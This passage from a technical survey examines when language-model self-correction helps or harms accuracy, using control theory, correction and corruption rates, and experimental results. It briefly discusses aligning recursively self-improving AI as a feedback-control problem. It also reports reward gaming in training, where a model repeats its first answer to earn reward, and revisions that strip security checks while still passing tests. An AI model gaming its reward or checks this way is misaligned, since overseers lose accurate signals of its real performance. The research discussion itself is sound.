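ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a feedback action removes, ΔH_open is the most entropy that any action chosen without measuring the state could remove, and I(X; C) is the number of bits the controller C has gathered about the state X.

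Suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, which is two bits of uncertainty, and a controller can turn it by any number of steps. A fixed turn leaves all four positions equally likely, so turning the dial without a sensor reading (open-loop control) removes no uncertainty. If a sensor reports only whether the dial is in the upper or lower half, it supplies one bit, and one bit of uncertainty must remain. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback "essentially a zero sum game", meaning that each bit the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than open-loop control could. They do not mean that removing one error creates another. Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, rearranges the inequality to give the minimum information a controller needs to beat open-loop control by a chosen amount.

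### Self-critique and outside checkers

Part of this also holds as a theorem for language models. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a private person who appears nowhere in a model's training data. When the model critiques its answer, it uses the same weights and prompt, and perhaps some random numbers, none of which depend on the birthday. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, says that computation cannot create information about something it has no access to. However often the model revises its answer, it will be right about one time in 365.

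The theorem does little to limit self-critique when the question determines the answer. A model asked to multiply two large numbers, for example, has all the information it needs and lacks only a correct calculation. A second attempt adds more calculation and may succeed where the first failed. So information theory alone neither rules out nor predicts successful self-critique in mathematics, logic and much programming.

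An outside checker can supply missing information, and in simple cases the amount is easy to calculate. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries at most one bit, and much less if the result is predictable. Identifying the birthday requires about 8.5 bits, and the verdict on a first blind guess supplies about 0.03 bits on average. The model needs 183 guesses on average if the user says only "right" or "wrong", but at most nine if the user answers "earlier" or "later". This result is also a theorem, although it assumes that the model makes full use of each reply.

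Comparing a checker with the warning channel of Martins and colleagues is only an analogy, because their channel carries information about a random signal in advance, while a failed test reports on an answer the model has already written. The analogy suggests that outside information can reduce some errors without increasing others, but it gives no way to convert bits per round into points of accuracy.

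Touchette and Lloyd's open-loop term has a counterpart in experiments with language models. Telling a model to think again after every answer, right or wrong, uses no measurement. If this raises accuracy as much as a detailed critique does, the gain comes from the extra computation rather than the feedback. A fair test of a feedback loop should therefore compare it with the best open-loop use of the same computing time, as well as with a single attempt.

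### Where the theorems stop applying

The operator faces a new disturbance with every rod, whereas a model revising one answer faces a single mistake that persists until something corrects it. In control terms, that mistake is a constant disturbance, which the operator with k = 1 removes after one cut. The same loop would amplify fast disturbances, but there are none when a model revises one answer. Bode's integral applies more closely to a steering controller that adjusts a model's activations at every word, if the loop is roughly linear.

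The theorems also count every output, but a language model's drafts need not count. The operator cannot undo a cut, so a correction only helps the next rod. A loop around a language model can inspect a draft before anyone uses it, stop when the draft is good enough, or go back to an earlier version. Suppose a program returns the first draft that a sound verifier accepts, or the original draft if none passes. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, just as a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. This loop can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, where "right" means having the property that the verifier checks, because it returns either a draft that the verifier accepted or the unchanged original.

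A further difficulty is that correctness is usually all or nothing. In Bode's integral, halving one disturbance offsets doubling another, but a multiple-choice answer cannot become half as wrong. Fang and Zhu's bound likewise assumes errors that vary continuously. A similar lower limit on error does exist for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model errs at random on 30 percent of them, and a controller that has only the results of earlier questions may reverse its answers. The error rate stays at 30 percent on answers the controller leaves alone and rises to 70 percent on those it reverses. But a critic that rereads the current question and answer has more information than this controller, so the limit does not apply to it.

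Finally, different kinds of failure do not correspond to different frequencies. Unlike waves in a linear loop, invented facts, political bias and faulty arithmetic do not pass through a language model independently, and no fixed rule determines how much one increases when another is reduced. Even in a steering loop, frequency would describe how quickly the activations fluctuate from word to word, which has no fixed relation to the kind of mistake a reader sees.

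The proven laws in this literature conserve or limit entropy, average logarithms and the variance of signals. None of them conserves the number of wrong answers, and a proposed conservation law for undetected errors is only a conjecture.

### The dispute over the analogy

Some researchers think control theory has much more to offer. *Out of Control* (2025), a position paper, argues that AI *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, needs formal control theory, and lists a lack of formalisation among the gaps in current work. The blogger beren makes a more detailed case in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly produces a more capable version of itself. A common worry is that small flaws in the first version's values would grow over successive versions, so developers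 would have to get those values exactly right at the start.

The blog post compares this plan to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing a launch angle and never touching the controls again. No angle would be accurate enough, and physicists who didn't know about feedback might conclude that nobody could reach Mars. Real spacecraft get there by measuring and correcting their course. Developers could similarly start with a reasonably well aligned model, then test and correct it after each round of improvement before starting the next. According to beren, feedback makes the starting point less critical, works with only a rough model of the system being controlled, and often needs a controller far simpler than that system. Delay, which does much harm in ordinary feedback loops, might be easier to handle here because developers could pause between rounds.

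A rocket has a well-defined target and good sensors, so navigators can measure its distance from the planned course. The comparison with language models is weaker here because nobody has a similarly clear definition of an aligned model, or a reliable way to measure how far a given model is from being one. beren lists both as open questions and asks for tests that cover most of the ways a model's values could drift. Building those tests is the main difficulty. If developers had a trustworthy measure of alignment, they could train a model on it directly and would need control theory less. Feedback based on a faulty measure makes the reading look right but leaves the real error in place, as it did for the operator whose gauge read 1 mm too long.

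Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, already has this problem. People judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Nosrati and colleagues describe this as a control loop with the language model as the plant, human feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. During training, the reward model supplies both the target and the measurement, with no independent check, so an answer it wrongly scores highly counts as a success.

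Two other assumptions in the blog post are open to doubt. One is that a system kept close to its target behaves almost linearly, which makes crude corrections safe. This fails if a small change in a model gives it a new ability and its behaviour changes abruptly. The other is that turning up a control at least moves the system in the intended direction. Developers cannot take that for granted, since one model in Jiang and colleagues' word-count test did not respond to small requests. But the test also shows the value of the control engineer's approach, because an exact measurement let the researchers find out why the loop was failing.

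## Counting answers fixed against answers broken

The control theorems do not count wrong answers, but simple arithmetic does. Each question in a paired log falls into one of four cells, depending on whether its answer was right before and after the revision. For the arithmetic test in which Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions, Reitich reports these counts:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
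|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 305 | 114 |
| Wrong at first | 32 | 49 |

### The break-even point

Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right at first and p₁ the share that are right afterwards. The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right, here 32 of 81, or 0.395. The corruption rate γ is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong, here 114 of 419, or 0.272. Out of N questions, (1 − p₀)N start wrong and the revision fixes a share c of them, while p₀N start right and it breaks a share γ of those. Subtracting the broken answers from the fixed ones and dividing by N gives

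p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ.

For Llama this is 0.162 × 0.395 − 0.838 × 0.272 = −0.164, which is the fall from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. The identity holds for every paired log. Yang, Zhang and colleagues published an equivalent formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). Reitich later arrived at the form above, as did Liu and Meng, who worked separately and tested seven models.

A revision raises accuracy when (1 − p₀)c is larger than p₀γ, or

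c/γ > p₀/(1 − p₀).

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for every wrong one, which is 3 at 75 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent. To avoid lowering accuracy at 95 percent, a revision has to be at least 19 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. A revision that breaks more than one in 19 right answers therefore lowers accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

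The same revision can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose c is 0.30, γ is 0.05, and there are 1,000 questions. If a model starts with 700 right answers, revision fixes 90 of its 300 mistakes and breaks 35 right answers, so accuracy rises from 70 to 75.5 percent. If a model starts with 900 right answers, revision fixes 30 of its 100 mistakes and breaks 45 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 percent.

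Yang and colleagues asked two models the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and then asked each question again. Llama 3 8B broke 8.3 percent of its right answers and GPT-4 Turbo only 3.2 percent, yet Llama's accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1 percent while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6 to 92.1 percent. GPT-4 Turbo had so few mistakes that it needed to fix about 47 percent of them to break even, and it fixed 24 percent. If it had broken right answers as often as Llama did, its accuracy would have fallen even if it had fixed every mistake.

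Stronger models may also find their remaining mistakes harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) tested models on 500 problems and measured how many of their errors they fixed without outside help. GPT-3.5 had 66 percent accuracy and fixed 26.8 percent of its errors, while a DeepSeek model had 94 percent accuracy and fixed 16.7 percent. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. DeepSeek's rate is uncertain because it had only about 30 errors to fix. If these rates are accurate, revision improves GPT-3.5's accuracy if it breaks fewer than 14 percent of its right answers, and DeepSeek's only if it breaks fewer than about 1 percent.

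A strong model can meet this standard when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave Gemini 3 Pro logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify. It started at 97 percent accuracy, where the multiplier is 32, and reached 100 percent because it broke no correct answers.

The two rates tend to rise and fall together when only the prompt changes. When Yang and colleagues repeated the question, Llama 3 8B fixed 29 percent of its wrong answers and broke 9 percent of its right ones, averaged over three sets of questions. A prompt that told the model to look for errors raised these figures to 49 and 32 percent, and one that encouraged confidence lowered them to 15 and 4 percent. This trade-off resembles the waterbed effect, but no theorem requires it. Training the model on examples of both keeping right answers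 and correcting wrong ones improved both rates compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Repeating the revision

Now suppose the model revises its answers again and again, and every round has the same c and γ. The answers then form a two-state *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The states are "right" and "wrong", and the share of right answers after round t + 1 is

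p(t+1) = (1 − γ)·p(t) + c·(1 − p(t)) = c + (1 − c − γ)·p(t).

Accuracy stops changing when p(t+1) equals p(t), which happens at p* = c/(c + γ). Subtracting p* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − c − γ, so

p(t) = p* + (1 − c − γ)^t · (p₀ − p*).

With c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 85.7 percent and each round leaves 65 percent of the remaining distance:

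| Round | Accuracy starting from 70% | Accuracy starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
| 10 | 85.5 | 85.8 |

The break-even condition is the same as p₀ < p*, so revision helps a model that starts below the limit p* and harms one that starts above it.

Answers keep changing even after accuracy has settled. At the limit, where accuracy stays at 85.7 percent, each round fixes about 43 of every 1,000 answers and breaks about 43 others, so a user may get a right answer to a question in one round and a wrong one in the next. Fixes and breaks nearly balanced in a single round of revision when Stav and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The revision fixed the answers to 10.6 percent of all the questions and broke the answers to 9.3 percent,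 so accuracy rose only from 34.2 to 35.4 percent.

Comparing only the first and last answers misses changes that are later reversed. *BiVerify* (2026), which describes a self-correction method for mathematics, also tracks the answers in between. In its tests, 261 wrong answers ended up right. Another 27 became right and then wrong again, and 16 answers became right again after a revision had made them wrong.

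Accuracy alternates around its limit only if the multiplier 1 − c − γ is negative, so c + γ must be more than 1. In the extreme case, a model reverses every answer to a yes-or-no question. Both rates are then 1, and an accuracy of 70 percent falls to 30, returns to 70 and so on forever. If a model instead ignored its earlier answer and tried again with the same chance of success on every question, c + γ would be exactly 1. Alternation therefore requires a model that is more likely to be right after a wrong answer than after a right one. The error-hunting prompt had this effect on Llama 3 8B's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where c was 0.623 and γ was 0.454. But the multiplier there is only −0.077, so the predicted first overshoot is about a third of a percentage point, too small to explain any large oscillation measured in experiments.

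Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give the convergence formula as

Acc_t = Upp − α^t·(Upp − Acc_0), with Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS.

The paper's "confidence level" CL is 1 − γ and its "critique score" CS is c, so this is the formula above in other symbols. The name Upp, for upper bound, fits only models whose accuracy starts below the limit. For models that start above it, the limit is a lower bound. In one such case in the paper, the prompt "Are you sure?" made Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fall towards the limit.

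The paper estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict the results of five rounds. The predictions closely followed the measured curves for the combinations of eight models and eight question sets it tried. It also set Llama's starting accuracy to values between 0 and 100 percent, and accuracy converged on the same limit each time.

The design of this test favoured the Markov model, because the language model saw only its latest answer in each round. In an ordinary conversation it also sees its earlier answers and the user's repeated doubts. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) kept the whole conversation and told two models to "think again" nine times. They estimated the rates on 80 percent of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. By the tenth turn the prediction was off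 by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The error for Gemini is large because its accuracy had fallen by only about ten points. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at judging their own answers over successive rounds. If so, c and γ would not stay constant.

The rates can drift even if the model keeps no memory of earlier rounds, because some mistakes are easier to fix than others. Suppose 50 of 100 wrong answers are slips, each with a 60 percent chance of being fixed in any round, and the other 50 come from misconceptions that the model repeats every time. The first round fixes 30 of the 100, so c is 0.30. The second fixes 12 of the remaining 70, so c is 0.17. If revision never breaks a right answer, the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100 percent, but the 50 misconceptions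 are never fixed. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating the rates separately for each question. Its system revises an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right on the first try is below a limit specific to that question.

### Reitich's tests of the two rates

Measured rates are useful for design only if they help predict results on the next batch of questions or the next version of a loop. Reitich tested this in several ways, first by swapping the models' roles in the arithmetic experiment. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, it fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Mistral's low starting point explains part of the contrast with Llama. Llama's rates lowered its own accuracy by 16 percentage points, but they would have added 16 points to a model that started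 at 34.6 percent. The rest of Mistral's 51-point gain came from its better rates, with c at 0.80 and γ at 0.06.

The rates also depend on what else the model sees. Llama 3.2 wrote code for 960 small Python tasks, and 357 of its programs passed their unit tests. Reitich then told Llama to revise those 357. When Llama saw only the task and its own program, it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material written by Mistral, it broke 100. Of those 100, 83 still passed when revised without the added material, while only 11 programs broke without it and passed with it. Reitich did not include the 603 programs that had failed at first, so the results don't show whether the material helped to fix any. To offset the broken programs over all 960 tasks, revision would have needed to fix about 17 percent of those failures with the added material and about 5 percent without it.

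The order of the options also affects both rates. In another test, Llama wrote four answers to each of 200 GSM8K problems and a third model, Qwen 2.5, chose one. With Llama's first answer counted as the original, shuffling the four answers raised c from about 0.26 to 0.35 and γ from 0.02 to 0.08. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 77.0 percent, a difference of five questions that could be chance. The two rates therefore depend on the whole procedure, including its prompt and questions, and are not fixed properties of a model.

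To test whether the rates predict accuracy on new samples, Reitich generated three sets of 500 arithmetic problems, estimated the rates on two sets and predicted accuracy on the third. When Llama helped Mistral, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. Each set had equal numbers of problems at five levels of difficulty, or depths, based on how many operations were nested inside one another. The average error was small partly because errors at different depths cancelled out. When all the problems had the same depth, the average error of the same rates rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8.

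Designers seldom have such a convenient label for difficulty. On GSM8K, Reitich tried six features of the text, such as question length and number of sentences, and none separated the problems well. Values of c and γ measured on a benchmark are therefore likely to change when real users ask a different mix of questions.

The last test used loops with several steps. Mistral answered, then answered again after seeing Llama's solution, and Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if it seemed wrong. If Qwen's success depends only on whether the incoming answer is right, the rates for the two steps are enough to predict the final accuracy. This is the Markov assumption again, applied to a different operation at each step. Predictions from rates pooled over all problems overestimated accuracy on a new sample by 12.1 points for pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 points for the deepest arithmetic.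 Using separate rates for each type of problem cut these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. Combining rates gives a reasonable first estimate, but a developer still has to test the complete loop.

### Failures outside the four cells

An answer that is wrong before and after a revision counts as unchanged, even if it is wrong in a new way. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 mathematical statements into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that software can check. Lean rejects a badly formed statement but accepts a well-formed one that means something different from the original. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the meaning matched.

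When DeepSeek could retry using Lean's error messages, the number of good translations rose from 95 to 131, with 39 fixed and 3 broken. The number of well-formed statements with the wrong meaning fell only from 16 to 10. The retries fixed 14 of the original 16 but created 8 new ones. Three of the 8 had been good translations. The other 5 had been wrong in a way that Lean could detect and were now wrong in a way that it could not, and none of them affects c or γ. (The two that remained from the original 16 turned out to be errors in the reference translations.)

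The count also gives every mistake the same weight. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a weight λ for the harm of breaking a right answer relative to the benefit of fixing a wrong one, which changes the break-even condition to c/γ > λ·p₀/(1 − p₀). In one of Zhang's runs on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 381 answers and broke 44, a gain of 25.5 percentage points. If breaking an answer does ten times as much harm as fixing one does good, the 44 broken answers outweigh the 381 fixed ones. Such a weight may be realistic where people have already acted on the first answer. Zhang's experiments use only λ = 1, and a single weight still can't distinguish a harmless mistake from a dangerous one.

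Finally, the rates count only what the success rule checks. If a program counts as right when it passes its tests, a revision that removes a security check but still passes is not counted as a break. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools, warns that benchmarks based on pass rates often hide exploitable code. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 chains of repeated code refinement with GPT-4o and found that security could get worse, for instance when the model removed code that validates input. Even when prompts explicitly asked for stronger security, the degradation rate was 28.6 percent.

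## Experiments on self-critique without outside information

Self-critique is the easiest feedback loop to build because it needs only another prompt, and the first reports on it were encouraging. In 2023, Aman Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, in which a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. They reported gains on tasks including mathematics, programming and dialogue. Two other methods from that year, RCI and Reflexion, showed gains on question answering.

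### Why the early reports were too hopeful

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran such loops without using the correct answers. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again after reading the review. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. That drop could be partly luck, but accuracy also fell for the other three models they tested, and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives percentages of right answers.

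| | First answers | After one round of self-critique | When the loop revises only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 |

The last column explains many of the early gains. RCI and Reflexion used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could fix wrong answers without the risk of changing right ones. On a multiple-choice test, the model can even reach the right answer by elimination. This stopping rule has little practical use, because a user who has the correct answers doesn't need the model.

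*Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering* (2024) has the same weakness. The researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to check solutions they already knew were wrong, so the 13.6 percent rise in its accuracy doesn't show how many right solutions it would have spoiled. In one problem, it first gave a range of gains that it said would make a feedback loop stable, then correctly found that no such gain exists.

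Self-Refine had a different problem, a weak first prompt. One of its tasks was to write text that uses every concept on a long list. When Huang and colleagues ran the original prompts, the first draft scored 53.0 and self-critique raised the score to 61.1. When they wrote a clearer first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1. The original critique prompt had helped because it contained instructions that should have been in the first prompt.

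Self-critique also uses computing time that a developer could use for something else. Huang and colleagues tested a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 that read one another's solutions. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0 percent on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, without feedback, reached 88.2 percent.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found these faults across the literature. It found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model improve its own answers on general tasks. The exception is tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately, such as a question that asks for several names. The survey also concluded that models have more trouble producing a useful critique than acting on one.

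In contrast, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports gains for every model it tested when the critique prompt was neutral and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero. These two conditions are not always enough. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, at temperature zero, that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 91.5 to 88.0 percent, and Llama 2's from 62.0 to 43.5 percent. Another wording limited Llama 2's fall to four points, but on CommonSenseQA it lowered accuracy the most of the three wordings they tried.

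### Liu and Meng's test of newer models

In *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Liu and Meng tested seven newer models on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. The other four lost accuracy, including GPT-5, which lost 1.8 points. The three models that didn't lose accuracy each changed fewer than 0.5 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. The paper's first version gives a rate of about 0.2 percent for Claude.

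The 0.5 percent boundary describes these models and is not a general rule. To break even, a model that breaks 0.5 percent of its right answers must fix 9.5 percent of its wrong ones if it starts at 95 percent accuracy, but only 1.2 percent if it starts at 70 percent. In Yang and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B broke far more than 0.5 percent of its right answers and still gained accuracy.

Liu and Meng's most useful experiment changed only the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and lost 6.2 points. That rate can account for a loss of at most 2 points in one round, so the loss must have built up over several. With a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before changing it, GPT-4o-mini stopped making right answers wrong and gained 0.2 points. The difference was far too large to be chance. Since the model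 and questions were the same, this is good evidence that the original prompt caused the damage. The new prompt made little difference for models that already spoiled almost no right answers.

But the prompt did little to correct mistakes. If a model changes no right answers to wrong ones, every fix raises its score, so a gain of 0.2 points means it fixed almost nothing. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can prevent harm, but real gains probably require training. They also tried stopping the loop once the model was confident enough. This prevented harmful revisions, but making the model state its confidence lowered its score by 3.8 points.

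### Why models spoil right answers

Huang and colleagues suggest that a well-prompted model's first answer is its best response to the question. A critique prompt changes the model's input without adding facts about the problem, and can lead the model away from that answer.

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and then added, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for every model, including those that reason at length before answering.

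| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Right answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 11.3 |
| o1-preview | 83.6 | 78.7 | 13.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 | 62.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 58.8 |

These figures imply that Llama changed about 67 percent of its wrong answers and 59 percent of its right ones, so it was almost as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. A model that checked its answers would show a much larger gap.

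Zhang and colleagues also examined the Llama models with a tool that extracts a provisional answer from each layer. The provisional answer switched with an average frequency of 14.1 percent after the critique prompt, compared with 8.3 percent when the model first answered. In Llama 3 8B, the pattern across layers after "Are you sure?" was very close to the pattern after "You are wrong," so the neutral-sounding question seems to affect this model much as a denial does.

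Another test, which also works on closed models, measures how deleting part of the conversation changes the probability of the final answer. When a model overturned a right answer, the critique prompt was most often the most influential part. When it kept the answer, the original question mattered more. This suggests repeating the question after the critique prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that doing so reduced the failures, as did fine-tuning on fewer than ten examples.

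The losses were larger in a text-based game where the model does household tasks step by step. GPT-4o completed 47 of 134 tasks at first and 19 after self-critique, and o1-mini went from 13 to 2. Zhang and colleagues compare some of these failures to human overthinking, because o1-mini wrote an average of 15.4 "think" steps in such runs and 5.3 in normal ones. But an agent that is stuck will also keep thinking, so the count does not show that overthinking caused the failures.

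Even a model that isn't swayed by the prompt has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests this separately from the ability to fix mistakes. It used eight open models with up to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model judged its own answer and, if it judged the answer wrong, looked for the first faulty step and started again from the step before. When the researchers supplied the correct verdict, this procedure raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent. When the models supplied their own verdicts, the share of right answers it made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers it corrected.

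The researchers tried to improve the verdicts by taking nine at a time and varying how many had to be negative before the model revised. The break-even accuracy in the table is calculated from the shares of answers broken and fixed. The loop raises accuracy only for models that start below that level.

| The model revises if | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Right answers left alone (%) | Right answers broken (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) |
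|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single verdict is negative | 68.3 | 66.9 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 36 |
| any of nine is negative | 94.6 | 30.9 | 21.4 | 8.1 | 27 |
| most of nine are negative | 70.2 | 69.9 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 33 |
| all nine are negative | 34.7 | 94.6 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 37 |

Requiring all nine verdicts to be negative protects more right answers but also prevents many fixes, so the break-even accuracy hardly changes. Most of the right answers that the loop made wrong came from runs that ended without the model accepting any answer, either because it ran out of attempts or because it judged the answer wrong and then couldn't find a faulty step. Returning the first answer in these cases worked better than requiring nine negative verdicts, and the loop then fixed more answers than it broke.

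To support the idea that stronger models are left with deeper errors, Li reports that GPT-3.5 classified 62 percent of its errors as calculation slips, while DeepSeek classified only 22 percent of its errors that way and attributed most of the rest to faulty logic or a misread problem. This evidence is weak because each model classified its own errors, and because DeepSeek's true correction rate could lie anywhere from 6 to 35 percent, a range that includes all the plausible values for GPT-3.5.

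Li shows more clearly that a model can fix an error without recognising it. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10 percent of its wrong answers but fixed 29 percent when told to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 flagged 82 percent and fixed 27 percent. Li suggests that Claude sometimes succeeded by solving the problem again. If so, the gain came from extra computation rather than feedback. Li also asked the models to point to the faulty step before trying again, which lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8 to 15.5 percent. A model that points to the wrong step may keep the real mistake in its new solution. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, new attempts succeeded two to four times as often when they began before the first real error.

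Models can also be too reluctant to change an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that fourteen open models left an average of 64.5 percent of errors in their own output uncorrected, although they could correct the same errors when a user or a tool presented them. Adding the word "Wait" cut this rate by 89.3 percent, to about 7 percent, so the models were already able to fix most of these errors. It remains unclear why models have more trouble detecting errors they have written themselves, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that methods for improving self-correction had not explained it. Together with the results of Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that a model's decision to revise depends heavily on who seems to be raising the doubt and too little on whether the answer is right.

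### Why a filter for harmful revisions is hard to build

Hu shows in *One Axis, No Brake* why it is difficult to let a model revise its answers and block only the harmful revisions. A revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the first answer was right. A filter that catches every such revision and lets every useful one through would therefore have to identify which first answers were right, which was the original problem.

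Hu tested how well a model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its words and its internal activations distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Each signal was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A confidence filter that blocked about 95 percent of harmful revisions would also block most of the useful ones. The models' written reasons for revising scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

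Hu also pushed a model's activations along a direction associated with being correct. This changed how often the model revised its answers, but harmful and useful revisions rose and fell together, so the model did not become better at keeping right answers while revising wrong ones.

These measurements come from Hu's main experiments, in which models revised after learning that other models disagreed with them, without seeing any arguments. The logical point applies equally to self-critique, but the scores might differ.

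Revision can still raise accuracy when the filter is imperfect. In the earlier example, revision fixes 30 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 45, lowering accuracy from 90 to 88.5 percent. A filter that blocks 80 percent of the harmful revisions and 40 percent of the useful ones lets through 9 breaks and 18 fixes, so accuracy rises to 90.9 percent. A signal with an AUROC of 0.7 can be good enough for this, and many of Hu's signals scored higher. A net gain is therefore compatible with Hu's argument that a model with imperfect self-knowledge cannot have a perfect filter.

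### Tasks that a model can check

How well a model can judge its answers depends on the task. Gemini 3 Pro's success with easily checked logic puzzles may also be partly due to the prompt. Stav and colleagues told the model to keep its original logic if its critique found no errors, an instruction similar to the verify-first prompt.

Early attempts to improve plans through self-critique failed because models were poor judges of their own plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports better results with a more detailed check. The model goes through the plan one action at a time, works out the state of the world before each action, and checks whether the action's preconditions hold. For example, a robot can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The prompt supplies the rules, so the model has all the information it needs, and each check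 is much easier than judging the whole plan. This fits the exception that Kamoi and colleagues made for answers that split into parts.

Self-critique also seems to help with toxic language and social bias, where the model has to recognise an objectionable phrase and replace it. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) finds it effective for both but, like earlier work, concludes that the effect is superficial because the immorality in the model's internal states changes little. The paper leaves out reasoning tasks because results on them are disputed.

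### Training a model to correct itself

Training can improve self-correction much more than prompting has. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent when it revised its answers. They first fine-tuned it on successful corrections, each a wrong answer followed by a right one. Accuracy still fell by 14 points on the second attempt because the model had not learned when to leave an answer alone. They then used another imitation method and added examples in which a right answer stays right. That model did not correct any wrong answers or change any right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy was 55.0 percent on both attempts.

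Imitation has a second weakness, because training changes the mistakes a model makes. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, avoids this by having the model practise on its current mistakes. But the model can also earn the full reward by answering well the first time and then repeating its answer. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages. The first stage trains the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness between them, so the model earns extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and a heavy penalty for spoiling a right one.

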